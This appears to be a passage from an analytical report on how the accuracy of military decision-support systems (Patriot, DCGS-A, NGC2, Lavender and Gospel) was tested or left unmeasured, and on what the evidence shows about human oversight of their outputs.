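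The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. Patriot classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the absence of an IFF reply. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made the criteria so broad that a jet descending towards the airfield could meet them. The board thought the Army should have used much narrower criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

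The Patriot crew checked whether the Tornado was friendly by interrogating it in Mode 4, which is encrypted, and received no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned its aircrew. All the coalition's aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. But if the power supply had failed completely, the Tornado may not have been able to reply in Mode 1 either.

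Technicians had checked the IFF on the ground before the engines started, and it had passed. Investigators found no firm evidence that it replied to any interrogation during the mission. The officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF signal with a control authority after take-off, which would test the equipment in flight, where its failure could be fatal.

The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery, and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The board described the battery as operating autonomously, meaning without direct links to headquarters. The word does not refer to Patriot's auto-fire mode. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew launched the missile, so a person had the chance to reject the classification.

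The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed its training, but the exercises concentrated on recognising generic threats and gave less attention to threats specific to Iraq and to spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile. The crew complied with its rules of engagement, which the board judged too weak to protect friendly aircraft from this kind of mistake.

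The Register (2004) quotes a description of the crew as "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions", but the official summary calls them fully trained. Both could be true, since a soldier can complete a course without seeing the system get something wrong. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The airspace planners, for instance, had not accounted for the Patriot batteries' positions when they wrote the procedures for returning to base.

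On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, instantly killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The British board investigated only the Tornado, so its findings about the broad criteria, the missing codes and the one-minute decision may not apply to White's death. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, and the pilot bombed a radar in response.

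### What the inquiries recommended

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, examined all three incidents. Its full report is classified, but the Pentagon released a summary. According to Fox News, the panel called Patriot a "substantial success" in the invasion, in which it appears to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Counting the two friendly jets, it shot down 11 targets, nearly a fifth of them friendly. That fraction doesn't measure how often Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft, because it leaves out those that flew past the batteries safely. With those included, the rate could be very low and still be unacceptable to the pilots.

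SpaceNews reported that the panel thought Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It also criticised the performance of the combat identification systems and the Army's inability to combine Patriot's radar data with information from other sensors.

Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as saying that the problem behind the shootdowns was "not exactly a surprise". The panel was puzzled that the deficiency had never attracted enough support for "a robust fix". If the problem was already known, more testing alone would not have protected the Tornado. Somebody also had to change the software or make sure that crews knew about the weakness.

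The American panel wanted operators to have a greater role, but in the Tornado shootdown that the British board investigated, an operator already made the decision to fire. That operator had a minute to decide and little to go on besides a symbol showing an incoming missile and the lack of an IFF reply. A greater role would have helped only if it came with better information or with practice at recognising a false alarm. The British board's findings on criteria, communications and training address those needs more directly. The American panel's criticism of data sharing also addresses the need for information, since a crew that could see the other sensors' data would have had some reason to doubt its own display.

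John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air and missile defence, examined Patriot's automation in *Patriot Wars* (2017). CNAS (2017), the Washington think tank that published his report, describes the causes of the shootdowns as "a complex mix of human and machine failures". This is closer to the British view than to one that mainly blames excessive autonomy. It also means that reducing the automation would be only a partial remedy, because a badly prepared crew would still make mistakes with less help.

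Neither the Vincennes's crew nor the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado seem to have had much practice with the failures they encountered. The Vincennes had not been in combat before, and the investigators wanted the Navy to review how it taught operators the strengths and weaknesses of the identification indicator. At the last step, the Vincennes's crew disregarded accurate altitudes, whereas the Patriot crew accepted a false missile identification. Knowing how the equipment usually failed would have given someone in each crew a reason to make one more check.

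Ordinary drills may not provide that knowledge. If every track in an exercise is hostile, a crew that fires every time gets a perfect score, and its instructors cannot tell whether it would recognise a mistake. Fogarty recommended in 1988 that some of the drones in the Navy's live missile exercises should fly like airliners, with the proper codes, close to simulated hostile targets. A Patriot crew would need similar exercises with friendly jets, including some whose IFF had failed.

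## DCGS-A: test reports and soldiers' accounts of a US Army intelligence system

Army intelligence analysts usually have more time than Patriot crews, but far more to read. The Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A) is a suite of software that takes in intelligence reports, helps analysts connect them and passes the results to commanders. By 2012 the US Army had spent more than $2.3 billion on it, according to Defense One's *Distributed common ground system comes under fire* (2012). Several units in Afghanistan complained about it and asked for software from Palantir, a Californian data-analysis company.

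Unlike FRESH, DCGS-A went through formal operational tests. The Army's test command ran them, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reviewed the plans and judged the results. DOT&E reported extensively on crashes, delays and workload, but did not report how often the system gave analysts a wrong picture of the enemy.

### From raw reports to a target

DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2016) describes how analysts in a 2015 test used DCGS-A to find a workshop making homemade bombs. The system takes in feeds from more than 700 sources. It converts each report to a common format and files the contents under one of 12 types, such as individual, place, vehicle or event. Then it checks whether the person or place is already in the database, merges duplicates, and links entries that have something in common.

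The analysts searched old reports and identified the chief bomb maker and a village where insurgents had hidden bombs. Recent imagery showed crates and more vehicles than before. Intercepted communications and informants' reports placed the bomb maker in the village. The analysts concluded that insurgents were training people there. They used the mapping tools to work out the routes in and out and where the enemy might be waiting. The unit then targeted the workshop. The operation took five days.

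People drew the conclusion, but they relied on the software to merge and link records. Suppose the database holds two men with similar names, a bomb maker and a shopkeeper. If the program merges them, the shopkeeper's visitors and phone calls will appear on the bomb maker's link diagram, a chart of who knows whom. The diagram will look more detailed than a correct one, and perhaps more convincing. If the program lists the bomb maker as two people because his name is spelled two ways, each entry will have only some of his contacts, and an analyst may overlook him. A test of accuracy would have to count both kinds of mistake.

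### A laboratory test and a field test

Army leaders described DCGS-A as proven. The Washington Times (2012) quotes one general saying troops had used it "effectively in Iraq, Afghanistan and around the world" and that the Army believed it helped commanders protect their forces. Another, Major General Harold Greene, said it reduced the amount of hardware the Army had to buy, but neither statement includes an error rate.

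DOT&E judges a system effective if its users can carry out their mission with it, suitable if they can learn it and keep it running, and survivable if it withstands attack, which for DCGS-A meant mainly cyber attack. DOT&E's *DCGS-A* (2012) describes two tests of the same version that gave very different impressions of it.

The first test took place in a laboratory in Arizona in 2011. An essential function failed every 3.8 hours on average, although the requirement was 160 hours between failures, but operators could carry out all key missions. DOT&E judged the system mature enough to enter production before a field test. In May and June 2012, a brigade used the system in the field in Georgia, and DOT&E found it not effective, not suitable and not survivable.

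The main reason was that the tools for combining reports ran only on computers in the top-secret area, while most of the reports were on computers outside it, at the lower classification of Secret. In the laboratory, one secured door separated the two areas, but in the field there were guarded entrances and barbed wire between them, and analysts had to keep walking back and forth and sending data through a security filter. The laboratory testers had missed this problem, partly because weak training and immature procedures were taking up their attention. Reboots and failures also interrupted operators in the field about every eight hours, and they often had to redo lost work.

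The Army's test command judged the system slightly more favorably than DOT&E did, calling it "effective with significant limitations" in an August 2012 memo that Defense One quotes. It agreed with DOT&E on the other two verdicts.

The Army then removed the top-secret part and fixed the critical security flaws. DOT&E said in November 2012 that this reduced version would be at least as good as the systems already in use, and the Pentagon approved full deployment in December. That was a low standard, since those systems included the earlier versions of DCGS-A that soldiers in Afghanistan were complaining about. The reduced version had also lost the software that partly automated combining reports, so analysts had to do more of that work by hand.

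### The 2015 retest

By May 2015 the Army had put the top-secret part back and made the tools available on both sides of the barrier. A brigade spent about two weeks at Fort Bliss, Texas, fighting both real and simulated opponents. The testers wrote ten stories about enemy activity, such as the bomb workshop and a plot to kill a mayor. They planted matching videos, intercepts and reports in a database that already held terabytes of other material, and did not tell the brigade what the stories were. This was a good design because the stories gave the testers reference answers.

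DOT&E's *DCGS-A* (2015), a short summary, states that the brigade discovered the planted data for all ten stories and drew appropriate conclusions. The full report bases that count on the test team's daily meetings. The recorded data confirm that analysts completed the expected work for only seven stories: all five about insurgents and two of the five about conventional warfare. In one of the other three, neither side fought as the testers had planned. For another, DOT&E could not find the brigade's products among the 6,090 files that the test command delivered.

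| Question | Result in the 2015 test |
|---|---|
| Did analysts complete the expected work on the planted stories? | Data confirm 7 of 10 |
| Did the system's target message match the location in its database to within 500 metres? | 9 of 10 usable records |
| Did the artillery's computer have the same location as the message, to within 500 metres? | 25 of 29 usable records |
| How long was it from receiving a report to sending a target message? | About 30 minutes (median of 91 records) |
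| What share of reports did the software match correctly? | Not enough data |

The two location figures measure whether the system passed on a position accurately, not whether the target was there. The brigade thought the locations were inaccurate, and DOT&E suspected that the half-hour delay was the cause. A truck moving at 20 kilometres an hour could be 10 kilometres away by the time the message was sent. But DOT&E could not confirm its suspicion because the test command had not supplied the true positions of all the simulated targets.

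The figure missing from the last row would have revealed confusions like the one between the bomb maker and the shopkeeper. The test plan called for that figure among its 113 measures of performance, but the test command reported enough data for only 61, which did not include the key measures of combining reports and targeting. DOT&E reasoned that the software must have matched reports well enough, because the brigade had succeeded with the stories, and it declared DCGS-A effective.

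That inference is reasonable, but good analysts can make up for their software's mistakes, and ten stories is a very small sample. A brigade that missed 26 per cent of such stories would still find all ten about one time in 20. The report also gives no count of false alarms, such as harmless villages that analysts took for bomb workshops. No second brigade looked for the same stories with other tools, so the test cannot show how much of the success was due to DCGS-A.

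The known errors were mostly about conventional forces. In one story the analysts located the enemy's reserve correctly, then mistook another unit for it and concluded that the reserve had moved. They corrected this by the end of the test. One tool showed some enemy units losing more than 100 per cent of their strength. In the story about the mayor, the analysts uncovered the plot, but the commander gave priority to another operation and did not intervene. DOT&E sensibly judged the quality of the information separately from the commander's decision, and counted this as a success for the analysts.

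DOT&E found the system suitable only if the Army trained its users intensively. Most users in the test brigade had been through two rounds of exercises, which DOT&E equated with 18 to 24 months of training for an average unit. Company technicians also worked alongside them. An ordinary unit might well do worse. The system was still not survivable, though DOT&E now attributed this to weaknesses in the Army's tactical networks, not to DCGS-A itself.

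Users rated the system between 49 and 50 on a standard usability questionnaire, where 70 is the usual threshold for acceptable commercial software. One tool failed twice during the pilot phase, destroying about 130 hours of work, and the analysts asked to go back to other software. Some battalion analysts tracked the fighting with pencil and paper and updated the database afterwards. The brigade's main server failed about every 28 hours. This was an improvement on 2012, but by then the Army had dropped its requirement of 160 hours between failures.

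### Why units in Afghanistan asked for Palantir

The soldiers' side of the dispute became public largely through leaked messages and memos. In November 2011 the 82nd Airborne Division's intelligence staff in southern Afghanistan asked for Palantir, which would cost $2.5 million. In the request, quoted by The New Republic, they wrote that relying on DCGS-A meant "operational opportunities missed and unnecessary risk to the force". One soldier on his sixth combat deployment said that with Palantir he could assemble more detail, and faster, than ever before.

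Complaints continued after the Army approved DCGS-A for full deployment. The Washington Times (2014) describes an internal survey of four units in Afghanistan, in which soldiers of an engineer brigade said that even after training the system was "too complex and overwhelming for most to use". According to The Washington Times (2013), an earlier report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, found that users thought Palantir was easier to operate and saved them time. Stars and Stripes reports that DCGS-A required 80 hours of basic training.

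Greene replied that Palantir performed only 8 to 10 per cent of the functions the Army required of DCGS-A. RAND's *Calling for a Time-Out in the Army Intelligence Software Debate* (2013) partly supports him. It describes Palantir as a competitor to several applications in DCGS-A, not to the whole suite, and says that its link analysis was especially useful against insurgents. (RAND disclosed that one of its trustees worked for Palantir.) So a unit that preferred Palantir may have been comparing one good tool with a suite that also handled imagery, weather and targeting. But if the unit needed link analysis at the time, it gained little from the other functions.

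The Army also objected that the two systems were incompatible. Colonel Charles Wells, who managed DCGS-A, said Palantir organised its data differently and joining the two would take fundamental changes. *Special Forces, Marines Embrace Palantir Software* (2013) reports his objection, but also GAO's finding that Special Operations Command had worked out a way to use them together. GAO's finding weakens the objection, though an arrangement that works for one command may not work for the whole Army.

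More training was another possible answer, and the 2015 retest partly supports it, because a well-trained brigade did useful work with the system. But usability scores were much the same in all three surveys taken during the test, even as users gained a little more experience.

Soldiers' accounts of crashes and lost work are good evidence, because users can recognize these faults without a reference answer, and the tests found the same ones. Their requests for a replacement are also good evidence of demand, which matters because even an accurate tool cannot help analysts who avoid it. The requests are weaker evidence of how widespread the dissatisfaction was, since satisfied units had less reason to write to the Pentagon. AP's *Special ops troops using flawed intel software* (2015) reports that all six special operations units that requested Palantir said their existing systems did not meet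 their needs, but units asking for a replacement would be expected to say so.

The accounts cannot show that Palantir's conclusions were more often right than DCGS-A's. The soldier who praised its detail and speed could judge those himself, but he could not tell from the screen whether the program had mistakenly merged two men's records. Officers credited Palantir with helping soldiers find roadside bombs, and finding a bomb where the analysis predicted one confirms that prediction. Calculating an error rate would also have required records of the searches that found nothing and the bombs that went off elsewhere. A system that is easier to use may improve analysis by leaving more time for checking, or worsen it if a clear diagram discourages checking.

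Defense One's *The War Over Soon-to-Be-Outdated Army Intelligence Systems* (2016) describes two letters in which soldiers said that DCGS was out of service before and during the American strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The office of Duncan Hunter, a congressman who had long criticised the Army over the system, supplied the letters. Even if the letters are accurate, they do not establish that a working system would have held the right information or that anyone would have looked it up in time.

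A direct comparison could have settled much of this. Testers could have given the same planted stories to two similar groups of analysts, one using Palantir and the other using DCGS-A's link-analysis tools, and counted each group's correct links, false links and hours worked. The Pentagon's acquisition board discussed a comparative test in December 2012. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2013) said that the Army must carry one out, but that the two sides had not agreed on its content. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2014) said that the Army had addressed all earlier recommendations, but gave no results from a comparison.

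The Washington Times (2012) reported that the Army had withdrawn an earlier field report favourable to Palantir and issued a less favourable version. The Army denied trying to block Palantir's software, according to Inside Defense.

### Palantir wins the contract

In 2016 Palantir sued over the Army's plan for the next version of DCGS-A. According to The Washington Times (2016), it argued that the Army was starting another risky development project "while soldiers wait". Palantir won, and the Army had to consider whether commercial products could meet its needs before paying for new development. The case was about procurement law, so the result is not evidence of whose analysis was more accurate.

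The Army then tried products from Palantir and Raytheon in 2018. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2019) reports that users found the new software useful and easy to use, a clear change from 2015. The first phase of the trial was meant to measure each product's performance but didn't produce adequate data. DOT&E thought that other test events made up for this well enough to support a contract. The Army chose Palantir for a contract that could be worth more than $800 million, according to MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley's data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence*.

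Palantir also won the contract for a second product, Capability Drop 2, a cloud database with analysis tools. The Army planned to assess it in autumn 2022 using observers' notes, surveys, interviews and screenshots. DOT&E refused to approve the plan as an operational test because none of these methods could show whether the picture of the battlefield was accurate or complete. To check that, testers would need to compare the picture with what was really there.

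The Army went ahead with the event anyway, calling it a customer test. Nextgov's *The U.S. Army Is testing a data platform just for intelligence officers* (2022) reports that a programme official hoped it would lead to release among more than 50,000 intelligence staff. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2022) concluded that the event had given the Army useful data for improving the product, but DOT&E could not determine whether the product gave users accurate and complete intelligence.

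DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2023) reported signs that the analysis tools might work well with an adequate database. But users had been unable to bring in enough data from the required sources to do their job. DOT&E had been urging the Army since 2014 to acquire automated tools for collecting and analysing test data, and the Army still did not have them. In October 2024 the Army announced in *Cloud-Based Intel Tool AIDP Rolls Out to Army Units Globally* (2024) that units around the world were receiving the product under a new name.

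The Army had moved from software its users disliked to software they liked, without measuring the accuracy of either. Palantir's products may well be better. The company also supplies the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform on which a false link can do more immediate harm.

### The September 2025 memo

In July 2025 the Army awarded Anduril a contract worth about $100 million to build a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners. The system connects commanders, soldiers, vehicles and sensors, and provides shared data and planning tools. Anduril boasted that a prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reports. Zach Kramer, who runs the company's mission command office, told reporters that it would release this system and keep improving it rather than wait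 to build a perfect one, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025).

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official, signed an internal memo on the security of the NGC2 prototype. Pomerleau quotes its finding of "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The Army could not control who saw which data or verify that the software was secure, and according to Stone, the memo added that "we cannot see what users are doing". Chiulli warned that an enemy could probably gain lasting, undetected access and wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk".

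The Army replied that it had already mitigated several of the problems. Reuters reports that Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and that Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform. These replies may be consistent with the memo, which described the prototype in early September and covered other companies' applications as well as the main platform. Reviews of early versions are also meant to find flaws, and The Defense Post describes the memo as part of a wider effort to find and fix them.

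The memo addressed security rather than the accuracy of the system's advice, but the missing record of users' activity makes both harder to assess. The Vincennes investigators had such a record from Aegis. Without one from NGC2, investigators would struggle to establish what an officer saw before a mistaken order, and testers could not count how often users followed wrong information.

Congress moved to withhold half of the programme's development money until the Army secretary submitted a detailed report, according to The Washington Times (2025). In July 2026 the Army tried the system in a large exercise in California and declared it ready to scale. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) said the exercise was testing "decision speed at the operational level". Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division used the prototype, called it "functional but not optimized" in Army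 Times' *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (2026). Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* that Anduril won a five-year deal in October, worth up to $1.8 billion, to bring the system to more units.

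## Lavender and Gospel: target recommendations in Gaza

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used Lavender in Gaza to help find suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that it was right about 90 per cent of the time, whereas the US Army's testers never established how often DCGS-A linked a report to the wrong person. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures rather than people as targets, and neither the IDF nor its critics seem to have given an accuracy figure for it.

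Most public information about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call. Its sources were six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts, and the IDF rejects the investigation's central claims. Some of the officers described their own part in strikes that killed civilians, which they had little reason to invent, but officers who were satisfied with the system had less reason to talk to a critical magazine.

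### From surveillance data to a strike

According to the officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone who scored above a threshold went on a list of potential targets, which held 37,000 names at its peak.

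The officers did not say which characteristics counted most. +972 Magazine takes some examples from a 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, recommends building such a machine without naming Lavender. The examples include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. If Lavender used these signs, the war would have made them less informative, because hundreds of thousands of civilians were fleeing their homes and, as one officer said, people in Gaza change phones all the time in wartime.

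The IDF describes a different process in a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), and in a longer account of its intelligence tools (IDF, 2024).

| | Officers quoted by +972 Magazine | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| **What Lavender produces** | A score for each person and a list of suspected militants | Cross-referenced intelligence from existing sources |
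| **What the analyst does** | Checks that the target is a man | Examines the intelligence independently and decides whether the person is a lawful target |
| **What happens before a strike** | An officer checks expected civilian deaths against a preset limit | An intelligence officer approves the target, then a commander assesses the strike individually and decides |

According to the officers, other software then tracked the people on the list. One program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a target entered his family's home, and the air force bombed the house.

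According to the IDF, Gospel combines separate datasets and suggests objects that are more likely to have a military connection. An analyst must investigate each suggestion before proposing a target. In AFCEA's *Targeting Tomorrow*, Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal scholar who has taken part in deliberations about targets, describes the stages before this review. A system called the Alchemist collects information, the Fire Factory sorts it into categories, and Gospel turns the result into possible targets. Some steps are simple if/then rules, as in the expert systems of the 1980s.

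Public claims about Gospel mostly concern its speed. +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, as saying that the army's AI produced 100 new targets a day in 2021, whereas people had once produced 50 a year. Mimran said that Gospel supplies around 200 targets in seven to ten days, work that would take 20 to 30 officers about 300 days. Kochavi's figures imply that the software is 730 times as fast as the old method, and Mimran's imply 30 to 43 times. They may have been counting different things, and neither gave the share of targets that turned out to be wrong.

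Mimran said that Gospel's 200th target is as good as its first, and the military told reporters that the system reduced civilian casualties. Critics called the system unproven at best, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Testing it would require agreement on what makes a building a correct target. A former intelligence official told +972 Magazine that every building in Gaza had something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wanted to make a high-rise a target could do so. By that standard, almost any high-rise the system proposed would count as a correct target.

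### Whether Lavender is only a database

The IDF told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" and not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The officers described a list of unconfirmed suspects, which is compatible with that denial. The IDF also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. That is harder to reconcile with a public statement by one of its own officers.

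In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, identified only as "Col. Yoav", gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides. He described software that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. He also said the army had used the system in the fighting of May 2021, but the officers said Lavender was developed for the war that began in 2023, so he may have been describing an earlier program. Or one program may calculate the scores while the database called Lavender stores them. Either way, the lecture is good evidence that the IDF had a system for scoring people, but not that officers followed the scores without checking them.

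### What the 90 per cent measured

The officers said that intelligence personnel manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found Lavender 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale, about two weeks into the war. Ynet reports the same sequence. If this is right, the army drew a random sample and counted the errors before relying on the software more heavily, which the Pacific Fleet never did with FRESH.

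The sample contained only people Lavender had selected, so the 90 per cent figure measures how often a selection was correct and does not show how many militants the system missed. The number missed matters less to civilians than to the army, but it is relevant to any claim that the system was a good way to defeat Hamas.

The personnel who checked Lavender's output supplied the reference answers, and nobody has said what evidence they used or whether they saw Lavender's scores first. They could hardly have questioned several hundred people in Gaza, so they presumably relied on intelligence files. If those files came from the same intercepted calls that Lavender had analysed, the check would have repeated some of Lavender's mistakes. For example, the software and the checker could both mistake two residents with the same name and nickname for one man, a confusion that the officers mentioned.

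The standard for a correct identification is also unclear. The officers said that the check measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and employed its police and civil defence workers. The IDF defines a lawful human target much more narrowly, as a member of an armed group such as Hamas's military wing or someone taking a direct part in hostilities. A checker who looked only for affiliation would have marked a Hamas-employed rescue worker as correctly identified. One source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said that they counted civil defence workers as militants in the training data, which would have led the software to do the same.

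B., a senior officer, said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the air force then bombed whoever had it. A check on whether the named man belonged to Hamas would have found no error in these cases, because the name was correct. If the sample was checked that way, the 90 per cent figure left out the kind of mistake B. considered most common.

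B. also said that on days without enough targets, officers under pressure to find more lowered the threshold and attacked people with lower scores. At times they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the machine then produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". Lowering a threshold normally raises the error rate, because the people it adds resemble known militants less closely. In a hypothetical case, a strict threshold selects 25,000 people, 10 per cent of them wrongly, and a looser one adds 12,000, 25 per cent of them wrongly. The longer list then contains 5,500 mistakes, or about 15 per cent. The army would therefore have needed to check a new sample each time it moved the threshold, but the officers mentioned only one. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* likewise found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

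### A fixed error rate on a long list

If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, the list would contain 3,700 people who did not belong on it. Nobody has established that this rate applied to the whole list. Even if it did, a 90 per cent accuracy estimate from a sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the number of mistakes could plausibly be from about 2,500 to 5,000.

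Another rough check suggests a higher number of errors. +972 Magazine reported in 2023 that Israel estimated Hamas's strength in Gaza at about 30,000. If all 37,000 people on Lavender's list were supposed to be Hamas members, at least 7,000 of them could not have been, even if Lavender had found every real member. But the list also included members of Islamic Jihad, and the estimate was approximate, so the comparison gives reason to doubt the 90 per cent accuracy figure without providing a better one.

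The figure of 3,700 is not an estimate of deaths, because the air force did not attack everyone on the list and a strike on a home could kill many people whom Lavender had never marked. Two of the officers said that for a time the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Those deaths would have occurred even when Lavender identified the militant correctly, so its error rate does not include them.

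In earlier wars, the officers said, Israel's list of people to kill in their homes held only a few dozen senior commanders. An error rate of 10 per cent on a list of 50 means five mistakes, and analysts could recheck each case. The same rate on a list of 37,000 means 3,700 mistakes, and the officers said the army responded to the longer list by checking each name less. One said that mistakes were "treated statistically", so an officer who could not be sure about a particular man could still rely on the average.

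### Twenty seconds and independent examination

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day, mainly by listening to the voice to confirm that it was male. The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so a female voice meant that the machine had probably made a mistake. This check would catch the error if a militant's wife was using his phone, but not if his brother was. B. thought that he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

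The 20 seconds is one officer's estimate of the time his own part of the process took, and he said that someone still had to examine the expected civilian harm before a strike. That examination would be about how many other people might die, and might not reveal that the target was a civilian. Other officers agreed that confirming the target's sex was the only check they had to make on a junior militant's identity.

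The IDF says its rules never allow a tool's output to be the sole basis for identifying a target. The officers were describing what they did in practice, so both accounts could be true if units ignored the rules or commanders suspended them for junior targets. An intelligence official said an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the IDF's data-processing systems, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald. But B. was signing off too, so an officer's approval does not show how much he checked.

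The officers said that the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's selections as orders. If they are right, automation bias does not fully explain why officers followed the system, since an officer under such an instruction may follow it despite having doubts. Mimran described a milder form of this pressure in his interview with AFCEA, saying that officers have to explain their decision only when they depart from the system's assessment.

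Some of the officers defended the practice. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, because angry and exhausted people make mistakes, and the system should be compared with the analysts who would otherwise have done the work. But nobody has published those analysts' error rate, which is needed to test both B.'s argument and the IDF's claim that its tools make analysis more accurate.

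Another officer said that in war there was no time to investigate every junior suspect. The old method would certainly have taken too long. By Mimran's figures, it took at least 30 officer-days per target, so 37,000 targets would have taken more than a million officer-days. But at ten minutes a name, 30 officers working eight hours a day could have reviewed the entire list in about 26 days. The army could have used its original sample to test whether ten minutes was enough to find a borrowed phone or a shared name.

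A later report, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), describes an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 that let officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. This matches the higher of the limits that the officers gave, but it complicates B.'s statement that the army barely considered civilian harm in the first week and imposed restrictions only afterwards. According to Country News, the military acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after the attack, but said that its forces had still followed the law.

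The officers also disagreed about when the army bombed junior militants en masse. One said this lasted only a week or two at the start of the war. Others said the army approved Lavender's lists after about two weeks, and that everyone on them was added to the home-tracking software only some weeks later. If the mass bombing of junior militants had mostly ended by then, Lavender's lists led to far fewer deaths than the magazine suggests.

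### What records would settle the dispute

The IDF could resolve much of the uncertainty about Lavender's accuracy by giving an independent investigator the records from the original sample. These would need to include each person's score, the date, the threshold, the evidence the checker used and the definition of a correct answer. With a dated history of the threshold and the length of the list, the investigator could also judge whether the 90 per cent accuracy figure could have held later.

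Computer logs would be the best evidence for deciding between the two accounts of human review, provided that the software recorded when analysts opened each name, which intelligence they read and what they decided. If analysts verified every target independently and Lavender was wrong about one time in ten, they should have rejected roughly a tenth of the names. If they checked only for a male voice, they would have rejected almost nobody except women, and the logs would show decisions taking seconds.

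Investigators would then have to compare the approved names with the people the strikes killed, but the records needed to do so may not exist. The New York Times' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) found that the Israeli military routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes. The US Army had the same difficulty with Patriot in 1991, when it tried to calculate a success rate from engagements it had not recorded properly. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which is a reason to expect errors but does not show how often they occur.

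### More targets than an army could once find

Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, two Israeli legal scholars, argue that software like Lavender and Gospel removes a practical limit on attacks by finding targets that armies would otherwise miss. This would be true even if the software never made a mistake (Shereshevsky 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). The law of war permits an army to attack enemy fighters and military objects but does not oblige it to attack all of them. Armies have usually attacked fewer than they lawfully could, partly out of restraint and partly because they could not find the rest.

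To illustrate, Shereshevsky compares a human team that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year with a system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If every target were correctly identified, every strike were lawful, and each strike killed one civilian, the team's targets would lead to 100 civilian deaths a year and the system's to 18,250.

Israel's earlier wars in Gaza suggest that the supply of targets once limited the bombing. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of targets of military value after ten days in 2021 and after three weeks in 2014, when it was attacking 100 to 200 a day. In the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, it attacked 15,000 targets, about 430 a day, and had not run out.

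But the army had also changed what it was willing to attack. In the first five days, it classed 1,329 of its 2,687 targets as power targets, which include residential towers, banks and government offices. Three intelligence sources said the purpose of these strikes was to pressure Hamas through civilians. Gospel may have helped find some of these buildings, but it did not set that purpose, and experts in law and AI told +972 Magazine that the killing in Gaza resulted from concerted human decisions. Shereshevsky himself leaves open whether an army so hostile to its enemy would have caused much less destruction without the software. His argument seems strongest for the homes of junior militants, since the officers said that before the war Israel did not routinely track who these men were.

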